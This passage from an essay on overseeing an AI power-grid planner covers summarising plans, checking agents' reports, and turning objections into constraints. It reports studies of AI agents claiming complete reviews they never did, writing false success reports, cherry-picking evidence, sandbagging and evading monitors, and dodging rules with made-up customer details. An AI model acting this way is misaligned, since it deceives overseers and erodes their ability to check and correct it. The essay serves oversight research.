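Suppose the district has 4,000 homes, and a shortage would black out all of them every evening if the operators did nothing. Compared with doing nothing, the plan for Mill Lane leaves 3,980 homes better off and none worse off. Compared with a fallback schedule that cuts off Mill Lane once, the plan leaves the street's 20 homes without power on six more evenings and spares 120 other homes one evening each. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second would make a reader ask about Mill Lane, so a report should include both.

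The summary's baseline matters more if the specification already compares outcomes with doing nothing, as Dalrymple's sample specification does and Ammann's thesis also suggests. If the summary makes the same comparison, both omit any harm that would also have happened without the AI, so the summary won't help readers notice it.

### Summaries that software can prove

Ammann lists *abstract interpretation* among the ways to show that a system meets its specification. This technique replaces exact values with ranges that are certain to contain them, and the operators could use it to write summaries. Let *X* be the set of effects that a plan could have, *α*(*X*) the summary, and *γ*(*α*(*X*)) the set of all effects consistent with that summary. The technique guarantees that

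*X* ⊆ *γ*(*α*(*X*)).

The summary may therefore allow for effects that the plan can't have, but it never rules out an effect that the plan can have.

For example, the summary could give the fewest and the most evenings on which any street loses power. A typical plan would get "0 to 2", and a plan that cuts off one street on seven evenings would get "0 to 7". A policy can also have a range, but it has to cover every trajectory, including rare ones that a sample would probably miss. This can cause false alarms. If the analysis is too coarse to rule out seven cuts under any policy, every policy gets "0 to 7", and the reader can't use the range to tell them apart.

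The guarantee covers only the quantities the designers chose. A range for total unserved energy, such as 400 to 450 kWh, would be sound but wouldn't distinguish the plan for the street from the fallback schedule. If the model doesn't include ventilators, no range can cover them.

The operators could also require a statement of completeness, such as "every street that loses power more than twice this week appears below". The verifier can prove or refute this from the plan. Leaving out Mill Lane would then make the summary false, and software can detect a false statement much more easily than an omission.

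### Asking several summarisers

Drexler's use of multiple AI critics could extend to summaries. Several AI models would summarise a plan without seeing each other's work. One could write for a power engineer, another for a resident, and a third could look for reasons to reject the plan. Software would then show the reader the facts that appear in only some of the summaries.

Using several summarisers exposes an omission as long as one of them avoids it. If three models each mention the repeated cuts 30% of the time, independently, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will. If all three always miss them in the same plans, the chance stays at 30%. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests the true figure would be somewhere in between. Varying the instructions might help more than varying the models, because asking for the resident's view directs the summariser beyond the specification.

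A commenter on Drexler's post estimated that having groups of models check each other would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. For a grid plan, that much hardware could still cost less than paying an engineer for half an hour.

### How AI summaries go wrong

AI models often drop qualifications from the claims they summarize. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for conclusions that were broader than the original. A summary might turn a result about particular patients into a claim about patients in general, change the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people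 with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

Peters and Chin-Yee also tested whether asking for accuracy helped. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion of this kind. The numbers for the summaries were much higher:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
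| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models worse. The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with expert summaries written for a medical digest. The odds of a general conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure, so brevity alone doesn't explain the problem.

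Some of these changes, such as "did not increase" becoming "does not increase", would rarely mislead a doctor. All ten models are also old now. But a similar change could matter a great deal on the grid. A careful summary would state that the risk of injury is under one in a million, counting only what the model defines as an injury. If the summariser shortened this to "negligible risk of injury", it would remove the words most likely to make a nurse ask how the model defines an injury.

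Training a model on human approval can bias it towards whatever persuades people. Wen and colleagues trained models this way, and some learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked evidence. Cherry-picking is a particular problem in summaries because every statement in one can be true even when the selection is misleading.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading by accident. The operators might do better to reward a summariser when a reader reaches the same verdict from the summary as from the full plan, whatever that verdict is. The summaries would still reflect the reader's blind spots, but the summariser would not be rewarded for making a plan look acceptable.

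### What agents leave out of reports on their own work

Coding agents now write many summaries for people, mostly about work they have just finished. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the software's record of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. An AI model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the record.

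A short report has to leave out most actions, so those figures are not alarming in themselves. On average, agents abandoned 28% of the steps they had planned. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. The measure is coarse, since it sorts all actions into six types, and it doesn't show that the reports were wrong about the results. Still, if the grid's AI had to improvise one evening, its report the next morning might describe the cuts it had planned instead of the ones it made. So the operators should compare the report with the switches' records.

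Agents also misreport how much they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve recent models sets of files to review, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to explain the scope of their review. The files were short enough for each model to take in at once. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw nothing at all of at least one file. The reports from those incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

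| What the agent reported about the gap | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Admitted it | 20% |
| Did not mention it | 28% |
| Claimed a complete review | 53% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. When their reviews were incomplete, Grok 4.6 usually didn't mention the gap, while Claude Opus 5 never left it unmentioned but claimed a complete review 59% of the time. An AI that summarises a long grid plan could also skip the pages on Mill Lane and describe its summary as complete. The operators can guard against this by logging which pages the summariser reads, which is essentially how Smyth and colleagues caught the agents.

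In other reports, agents claim success they haven't established. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. In one session, an agent added code to set up missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. This study and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's used the same public collection of coding sessions, so they aren't independent evidence about agents in general. But users complain of similar problems elsewhere. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, about 10% of the user reports (679) involved an agent misdescribing its own actions.

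A plan summary should be easier to check than these reports. The full plan is written down before anyone acts on it, so the operators don't have to reconstruct what the AI did.

### Checking a summary against the plan

The operators could pick statements from the summaries at random and have someone compare each with the full plan. If 300 statements contained no errors, the operators could rule out an error rate above about 1%, assuming the checker catches every error. But the totals for Mill Lane would pass this check, because all three are true.

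To find omissions, the operators have to start from the plan. A reviewer can judge the plan from its summary alone, then read the full plan and judge it again. If the verdict changes, the summary probably left out something important. This test is more useful than checking whether the summary covers a randomly chosen switching operation, because most of what a good summary leaves out is unimportant. As with random audits, the operators would need test plans with known faults to learn much from comparing the two verdicts.

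AI can check far more statements than people can. Yang and colleagues built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave it a list of common kinds of misreporting, and had it compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of the agent's work. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

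Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with a small Anthropic model from 2025. It judged that the record supported 67% of a sample of 99 claims, but a person who checked the same claims found support for only 36%. The claims were harder than average, because simple matching rules had already settled the easy ones. Even so, most of the model's mistakes favoured the agent, so operators who relied on such a checker would trust the agent's summaries too much.

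Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing people the report, the plan and the record together, with each claim linked to the action that supports it. Software could also mark any claim of success that no action verified. In one session, an agent reported that all tests had passed although it had run none. The equivalent on the grid would be stating that nobody is at risk without having calculated it.

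Links to the full record help only if people follow them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, earlier models lost details when they repeatedly summarised their own long tasks, so OpenAI lets Astra search its earlier work for anything its notes omit. A person could also search a full grid plan, but someone who reads the totals for Mill Lane has no reason to. Extra information can also make people overconfident. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface for finding agents' errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

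### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a *chain of thought*. A summariser that could read the planner's chain of thought might report why the plan cuts off Mill Lane as well as how often. But it could give only the reasons the planner wrote down.

Those reasons may be getting less complete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers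 Astra better aligned than Sol overall. But the system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports a decline in monitorability on the company's standard evaluations, which don't encourage evasion.

Future models may reveal even less. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all.

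A summary of the grid plan's effects should therefore come from the plan and the world model, without relying on the planner's explanation. The chain of thought is still worth searching for signs of trouble. If the planner wrote that it had removed the street's name to avoid an objection, a reader should see that. But if the chain of thought contains nothing suspicious, the summary shouldn't present this as evidence that the plan is safe.

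The operators can partly work out why the planner chose these cuts without asking it. They can forbid repeated cuts to Mill Lane, run the planner again and compare the costs. If the new plan costs £40 more, they can write in the summary that the original plan would leave 20 homes without power every evening for a week to save £40. A planner that can underperform on purpose could make the alternative look more expensive than it is, so the operators should use a different planner to find the alternative.

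## Turning an objection into a constraint

Operators can forbid repeated cuts to Mill Lane for one run of the planner to see how much those cuts save. If they make the ban permanent, the reader's objection becomes part of the specification, and the verifier applies it to all 10,000 plans a year. A mistaken constraint can therefore block good plans for years, whereas a mistaken veto blocks only one.

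Only about six of the reader's 206 vetoes a year are correct, so turning every veto into a constraint would add about 200 needless constraints. Operators should first investigate whether the vetoed plan would have hurt anyone.

### From one street to a general rule

Suppose the reader is right about Mill Lane. The operators first record the objection in the reader's own words, such as "this street goes dark every night and that can't be right", along with the plan and the versions of the model and specification under which it passed. An engineer who paraphrases the objection as "unfair distribution of outages" is already guessing at the reader's reason.

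They then look for what provokes the objection, by changing one thing in the plan at a time until the reader stops objecting. Programmers do much the same when they cut down an input that crashes a program until only the part that causes the crash is left. Each edited plan still has to balance supply and demand in the model, or the reader will be judging something that could never happen. The answers might be:

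| Plan for the week | Does the reader object? |
|---|---|
| Mill Lane loses power on seven evenings (the original) | Yes |
| A different street loses power on seven evenings | Yes |
| Mill Lane loses power on four evenings, three other streets on one each | Yes |
| Mill Lane loses power on two evenings, five other streets on one each | No |
| Mill Lane loses power on three evenings, four other streets on one each | Yes |

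The second answer suggests that the objection isn't specific to Mill Lane. The reader accepts the fallback schedule, which cuts off each street once, and rejects seven cuts, so the highest acceptable number of cuts is somewhere from one to six. The last three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. If the reader answers wrongly one time in ten, all three answers will be right only 73% of the time. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer raises this to about 92%, if their mistakes are independent.

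A reader may stop objecting after an edit even if the harm remains. Someone who has never thought about ventilators may accept two evenings, although a single three-hour cut could kill a person whose ventilator has a two-hour battery. So the operators should also ask who could be hurt and how, and include people who know the street. Questions about a particular evening on Mill Lane might help the reader explain the objection, as questions about particular babies helped the neonatal nurses.

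The operators may now object that the same homes bear all the cuts, and that someone in one of them may need electricity to breathe. The model already tracks which streets lose power, so an engineer can turn the first objection into a constraint straight away. The second needs a new variable, such as how many hours each home can safely go without power. Engineers would have to find data for it, perhaps from a register of customers with medical equipment. If the register lists only 90% of these homes, the model will treat the other 10% as ordinary.

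Edits can reveal a missing variable even if nobody names it. Suppose a district nurse rejects a single cut to Mill Lane but accepts the same cut to a street that is identical in the model. No constraint written in the model's variables can rule out one of those plans without ruling out the other. Either the nurse is inconsistent or she knows something the model leaves out, so the engineers should ask her.

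Once they add the variable, they may not need a new constraint for ventilators. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that nobody reaches the resident before the battery runs out, the modelled risk of injury from a single cut is 1,000 times the limit. The cut would therefore violate the original constraint on injuries.

The repeated cuts do need a new constraint. The engineers write several candidates, from narrow to broad, and test them on plans that people have already judged. With 300 plans that readers accepted, the results might look like this:

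| Candidate constraint | Stops the original plan | Stops the same plan for another street | Accepted plans it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane never loses power | Yes | No | 2 |
| No household loses power on more than two evenings in any seven days | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No household loses power more than once in any four weeks | Yes | Yes | 60 |

The second candidate looks best. To write it formally, let *c*(*h*, *t*) be 1 if household *h* loses power on evening *t*, and 0 if it doesn't. For every household and every evening, the constraint is

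*c*(*h*, *t*) + *c*(*h*, *t* + 1) + … + *c*(*h*, *t* + 6) ≤ 2.

Small differences in wording matter here. A limit of two evenings per calendar week would allow cuts on Saturday, Sunday, Monday and Tuesday.

When a constraint blocks an accepted plan, somebody should look at that plan again, because readers miss 40% of bad plans and the constraint may be right. A constraint that blocks none of the 300 could still block up to 1% of good plans, by the same formula as for random audits. That would be about 100 good plans a year, at a cost of £200,000.

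The engineers must also check that some plan can meet all the constraints together, including on the worst evenings. Suppose the district has to cut power to one of its 200 streets each evening. That makes 365 cuts a year, or about 1.8 per street, so no plan can meet a yearly limit of one cut per street. A limit of two allows 400 cuts, which leaves only 35 for evenings when more than one street has to lose power. The fallback schedule must meet the constraints too, since the grid uses it whenever the verifier rejects a plan.

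Sometimes no acceptable plan exists because nobody prepared one. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war drawn up in 1960, contained only one option, according to the Nautilus Institute (2015). The United States would launch all its strategic nuclear forces as soon as a nuclear war with the Soviet Union began, and the plan had no provision for attacking the Soviet Union without also attacking China and the Soviet satellite states. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) recounts that top commanders and White House scientists objected to the scale of the destruction. A constraint against striking countries that had not joined the war could have ruled out this plan, but would have left no alternative. To act on such an objection, planners must divide the plan into parts that a commander can withhold.

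For the grid, the last step is to run the planner with the new constraint and show the reader the old and new plans side by side. If the reader objects again, the operators go back to editing. Otherwise, they add the constraint to the specification and record which objection it came from, so that engineers can reconsider the constraint if the reason for it no longer applies.

### What the loop requires of the reader

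Computer scientists have studied loops like this for decades. One is *counterexample-guided synthesis*, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the 2000s to write programs automatically. One piece of software proposes a candidate program that works on every example in a list. Another searches for an example on which the candidate fails and adds it to the list. The two steps repeat until the search finds no failure.

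Suppose the grid's 144 candidates all have the form "no more than *k* evenings in any *n* days", with *k* from 1 to 6 and *n* from 7 to 30. Each counterexample eliminates at least the current candidate, so the loop must end within 144 rounds. If each counterexample eliminated half of the remaining candidates, the loop would end in seven or eight rounds.

In automatic programming, the search checks candidates against a specification. The grid's engineers are trying to correct their specification, so a person has to decide which plans count as failures. The loop assumes that these decisions are consistent and that one of the candidates is right. If the objection is really about a ventilator, the engineers may run out of candidates, but they would then at least know to look for a different kind of rule or a missing variable.

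In 1987, Dana Angluin showed how a learner could identify a rule with the help of an ideal teacher, provided that a machine with a finite number of internal states can check the rule. The learner can ask whether a particular sequence is acceptable (a *membership query*) or propose a whole rule and ask whether it is correct (an *equivalence query*). If the proposed rule is wrong, the teacher must supply a sequence that it misclassifies. Angluin's algorithm always finds the correct rule. If the smallest machine that can check the rule has *n* states, the learner proposes at most *n* − 1 wrong rules first.

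The limit of two evenings in seven needs 22 states, because the machine has to track when the recent cuts happened. The learner would therefore make at most 21 wrong proposals, though it might also need hundreds of membership queries.

People would find equivalence queries much harder than queries about a single plan, because they would have to judge a whole specification, as the capture the flag players did. Angluin's teacher never makes a mistake on either kind.

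Angluin also showed that a learner can replace the equivalence query with random tests if an approximately correct rule is good enough. If a proposed constraint matches a reader's judgment on 300 random plans, it probably differs from that judgment on no more than 1% of all plans. But only 0.1% of the grid's plans are bad, so the constraint could still allow every one of them. The operators would do better to use AI to search for plans that people are likely to reject.

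Another approach needs no questions. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry developed a way to infer constraints from what people do. If software knows what every schedule costs and sees that human operators repeatedly passed over cheap ones, it can infer that they were probably following a rule. Their method assumes that a person chooses an allowed plan with probability

P(plan) = exp(*β* × reward) / *Z*,

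where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the best plan and *Z* is the sum of exp(*β* × reward) over all allowed plans. A constraint that rules out plans nobody chose makes *Z* smaller, so every plan that people did choose becomes more probable. The method adds the constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out anything people did. It repeats this until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

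For example, suppose a planner that minimized only cost would cut off some household on three or more evenings in 60% of weeks. The operators have 20 weekly schedules written by people, and none of them does this. A limit of two evenings makes each of those schedules 2.5 times as probable, because it rules out schedules that held 60% of the original probability. All 20 together become about 90 million times as probable, which is very strong evidence for the limit. A constraint that ruled out only 1% of weeks would make the 20 schedules together just 1.2 times as probable.

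The method assumes that people know the rules, never break them and otherwise come close to minimising cost. But operators also pass over cheap schedules out of habit, or because they never found them. The software would wrongly infer constraints from this behaviour and might forbid the improvements that made the AI worth using. It also couldn't learn about ventilators from operators who had never heard of any. It may work best for suggesting candidate constraints, which the engineers then test by asking readers about edited plans.

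### Translating the rule

Somebody also has to write the rule in the model's language, and an AI system would probably write at least the first draft. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that writing specifications is the bottleneck in checking AI agents' plans. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

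These figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave AI models English descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, and asked them to write each puzzle in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% of its versions had a solution, but only 24.8% described the same puzzle as the English. The 34.2% is for the best model the researchers trained for the task.

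In most cases, therefore, a planner could have solved GPT-4o's version perfectly and still produced a plan for the wrong problem. A valid proof fails in the same way if its model leaves out ventilators.

The percentages are a poor guide to how well AI would translate a grid constraint today. GPT-4o is old, and the models had to describe a complete starting situation and a goal, which leaves more room for mistakes than a single rule does. Many of the errors also had little to do with the puzzle. The models often declared object types, which other versions of these puzzles use but this one did not. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

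Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found much better results on a narrower task. Employees of a video game testing company wrote 90 goals in ordinary English, more than half of them by people with no experience of PDDL. Six 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were given a description of the game and a list of its objects, and had to write only the goal in PDDL. Their translations were correct 92% to 96% of the time.

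Half of the goals were impossible to express, for instance because the description had no variable for what the tester wanted, and the correct response was to refuse. But each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45 requests. On the grid, this could be the most dangerous mistake. An AI asked to protect people on ventilators might find no variable for them and write a rule that protects hospitals instead, and the operators would think they had dealt with the problem. Balyo and colleagues saw many more of these errors before they listed in the prompt the reasons a goal might be impossible to express. The grid's engineers should also tell the AI that it may refuse.

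A limit of two evenings in any seven days involves time and counting, both of which seem to make translation harder. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an AI model translates a problem written in English, and software checks the translation's grammar and vocabulary and whether a planner can find a valid plan. An AI critic then compares the translation with the original English. If any check fails, the first model receives the reasons and tries again. The loop stops when everything passes, when the translation stops changing, when the critic and other checks produce no useful feedback, or after three attempts.

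On problems with time or quantities, 73% of translations passed every check when the model had one worked example to follow, but only 7% matched the benchmark's own version. The comparison is strict, and a translation can be right without matching. The researchers therefore read 24 translations themselves and compared their verdicts with the critic's:

| | Faithful to the English | Not faithful |
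|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic agreed with them 13 times out of 24, about as often as a coin toss would. Its rejections were wrong twice as often as right. In one group of simpler problems, the repairs reduced the share of translations that matched the benchmark from 67% to 57%. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, but Rosa and colleagues saw the same general pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Passing automatic checks is therefore weak evidence that a constraint matches what the reader meant.

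Human translators aren't reliable either (experienced researchers mistranslated 15% of short formulas), so it makes sense to let the person who objected check the result. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a robot system that turns spoken or written instructions into explicit constraints and lets people inspect its interpretation before the robot acts. A plain-English version of the grid's constraint would probably expose a mix-up between homes and hospitals. Mistakes about timing are easier to see in examples, so the engineers could show the person checking the constraint one plan that it barely allows and one that it barely forbids. If the engineers had written "per calendar week" by mistake, the barely allowed plan might have four cuts in a row.

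### The cheapest plan still allowed

Even when an objection is translated perfectly into a constraint, the planner still looks for the best plan that remains. Its objective hasn't changed, so that plan is likely to resemble the one the constraint forbids. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, calls such a plan the *nearest unblocked strategy*. In his example, programmers ask an AI to make people happy and it proposes to give them heroin. They forbid heroin, so the AI looks for another drug that does much the same thing.

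On the grid, forbidding cuts to Mill Lane would move them to the next cheapest street, and the operators might have to add a similar rule for each of the district's 200 streets. The limit of two evenings in seven is much better, but a planner could stay within it by rotating the cuts among four streets, so that each loses power every fourth evening. Those streets would each lose power about 91 times a year, compared with fewer than twice if all 200 shared the cuts equally. The reader might not notice, because every week would look acceptable.

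Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem explains why a planner tends to end up at the limit set by a constraint. The constraint raises the minimum for something the objective omits, but it does not reward the planner for staying above that minimum.

Dantas and colleagues cite a study as experimental support for this argument, but the study supports a weaker conclusion. By their account, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they "found other unsafe routes".

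Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two fairly small AI models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, in 2,970 conversations with a simulated customer. The agents had to follow rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. In some conversations they acted without supervision. In others a verifier checked each action and could send it back with a reason, up to three times. The table compares unsupervised agents with agents whose verifier had the written rules:

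| Model and task | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, verifier | Completed unsafely, no verifier | Completed unsafely, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Blocking can't be the reason that the share of tasks completed safely is below 5%, because the agents almost never completed a task safely even without a verifier. The share rose slightly with the verifier in three of the four cases. More surprisingly, the verifier did little to reduce unsafe completions in most of them.

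The 94% figure applies only to one model in one setting, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. It counts individual proposals, so an agent that made the same forbidden proposal three times would add three successes. It also can't include every violation the researchers later found. Across all designs, 93.7% of this model's shop conversations contained an invented detail, such as a made-up customer identifier, but the verifier with the written rules stepped in during at most 157 of 345 conversations. Sah and colleagues point out that a verifier that only reads text has trouble distinguishing identifiers the customer gave from ones the agent made up.

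In their most striking example of an agent evading a rule, a customer didn't want to give personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, found an account and completed the task. But no verifier was running in that conversation, so the agent wasn't trying to get around a block.

Blocked agents usually failed to find an acceptable alternative. In the 28 conversations where a verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the reason was the same all three times, which suggests that the agent was stuck rather than searching for a loophole. Some agents did recover. For example, after the verifier stopped an airline agent from changing a booking too early, the agent apologised, asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and finished the task safely. Agents with either kind of verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as agents without one.

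This is therefore better evidence that weak agents don't know what to do after a refusal than that they find the nearest unblocked strategy. Yudkowsky's argument is about planners that search well, and the grid's planner is closer to that description than a small chatbot is. Dantas and colleagues are cautious about the state of the research and give seven of their nine main conclusions their lowest certainty rating.

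### Avoiding a patch for every plan

An agent that gets stuck needs more than a refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one while the model is still writing the action. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for robots. The software checks a plan while a model is still reasoning about it, reports the first step that fails, and prompts the model to start a new plan if the same kind of error persists.

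Both systems help a planner satisfy the rules it has. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover anything missing from the model of the task. Either system might help the grid's planner find a permitted plan sooner, but the planner would still be free to rotate the cuts among four streets.

Defenders of formal specifications can reply that this is an argument against narrow constraints. Adding a yearly limit of four cuts per household to the weekly limit would rule out the rotation and force the planner to use at least 92 streets. The operators would only have to decide that no household should bear too many cuts, without foreseeing each pattern. davidad proposed conservative limits for much the same reason.

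The losses from broad constraints add up, though. Suppose the operators add ten over several years, and each blocks a different 0.5% of good plans. Together they block about 500 good plans a year and lose £1 million in savings, more than the £700,000 it costs to have someone read every plan. The specification also gets longer, so auditors are more likely to misread it. The operators should periodically try to replace several old constraints with one that covers the same objections, and test it on the plans that led to the old ones.

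Improving the model can protect more people than adding constraints. Once the model includes how long each home can safely go without power, the existing limit on injuries protects people on ventilators on every street and at any hour. It also protects someone with a dialysis machine, even though nobody has objected to a plan that cut one off. A "has a ventilator" variable would not have protected that person, so engineers should describe the danger as generally as the data allow. Improving the model in this way is the best answer to Yudkowsky's argument, but it covers only the kinds of harm that someone has put in the model.

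The operators can also change the planner's objective. For each household, they could charge it £1 times the square of the number of evenings that household loses power in a week. Cutting off Mill Lane's 20 homes seven times would then cost £980, while cutting off 140 homes once each would cost £140. The £840 difference far exceeds the £40 the repeated cuts saved, so the planner would spread the cuts even without a limit. Counting cuts over a year instead of a week would also discourage the rotation. The operators would have to put a price on unfairness, which is harder than agreeing that seven evenings are too many. They would still want a firm limit for anything that could kill someone.

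How long the patching lasts depends largely on how many different things the planner can do. A grid planner can move power cuts between streets, change their timing or length, and use batteries and generators differently. Engineers can list most of these possibilities, so after a few years of objections, the planner might well have little left to exploit. An AI that can write software, hire people and buy equipment has far more ways to reach the same result, so there is less reason to expect its operators to run out of objections.

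Some objections never become constraints in the specification. The reader may go on objecting after every edit the engineers can think of, or may accept one version without being able to explain how it differs from the last. The engineers then have nothing to formalise, and the plan is still due to take effect that evening.

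## Whether an objection without a stated reason should stop a plan

An objection is evidence that a plan is bad even when the reader can't say what is wrong with it. The grid's reader raises about 206 objections a year and six are right, so a plan that draws an objection has about a 3% chance of being bad. For a plan that draws none, the chance is about 0.04%, some 70 times lower. These figures assume that unexplained objections are as accurate as the rest, but they may be less accurate.

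A 3% chance that a plan is bad can be enough to justify stopping it. By the time the reader objects, the operators have already paid for the review, so stopping the plan loses only the savings it would have brought. Stopping all 206 plans would lose about £400,000 in savings and prevent six bad plans, which is worthwhile if a bad plan costs more than about £67,000.

### How much force to give the objection

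The operators could record the objection and let the plan go ahead. They would lose no good plans, and a self-interested reviewer could not block anything, but all ten bad plans would take effect. Anyone who wanted a dubious plan approved could also submit it an hour before it starts, leaving the reader little time to find a reason to object. The record would still be useful, because engineers could later investigate the 206 plans, find the six bad ones and prevent repeats.

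An objection could instead delay the plan for a fixed time, say two hours, while an engineer looks for the reason. If the engineer finds the reason for half of the bad plans the reviewer objects to, the delay stops three bad plans and seven go ahead. About 200 good plans start late, which does little harm unless the evening's shortage is over by then. A biased reviewer could delay any plan, but only once. The main weakness is that the plan goes ahead when the time runs out, so people who want it approved only have to wait.

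A third possibility is to ask a second reader and stop the plan only if both object. If the second reader is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, both will object to 3.6 of the ten bad plans and about four of the 9,990 good ones. Compared with stopping every plan the first reader objects to, this saves about £385,000 a year and lets through 2.4 more bad plans, so it is the better choice unless a bad plan costs more than about £160,000. Real readers share fears and blind spots, so they would agree more often than this on both good and bad plans.

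The second reader should not know that anyone has objected. The operators could hide this by mixing the 206 plans with an equal number that drew no objection, which would cost about £6,000 more. They should also choose the second reader at random from people with different interests. Otherwise, a manager could keep choosing someone who approves everything.

Finally, an objection could stop the plan until somebody answers it. This prevents all six bad plans, but if the answers come too late for the evening, it also replaces about 200 good plans with the fallback schedule. This option gives a biased reviewer the most power. Someone who lives on Mill Lane could object whenever a plan cuts it off, and someone who expects the AI to take their job could object to everything. It is also unclear what would count as an answer to "this looks wrong". The operators could require a named person to find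 out whom the plan affects, discuss the findings with the reviewer and sign a decision.

| Effect of an objection | Bad plans that go ahead each year | Good plans blocked each year | What a biased reviewer can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but someone records it | 10 | 0 | Block nothing |
| Two-hour delay | 7 | 0, but 200 start late | Delay any plan once |
| A stop if a second reader agrees | About 6 | About 4 | Block nothing |
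| A stop until someone answers | 4 | About 200 | Block any plan until someone answers |

The operators could use a second reader for most plans and require an answer to the objection when a mistake could kill someone. A list of dangerous plans drawn up from the model would not include the street plan, so the reader should be able to invoke the stricter rule by saying that somebody might die, without explaining how.

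### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The rockets were built from stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal the joints too slowly. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had got past the first ring in some joints.

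The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony about the teleconference that followed. When someone asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he had no further data. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get measurements of how well the rubber sprang back.

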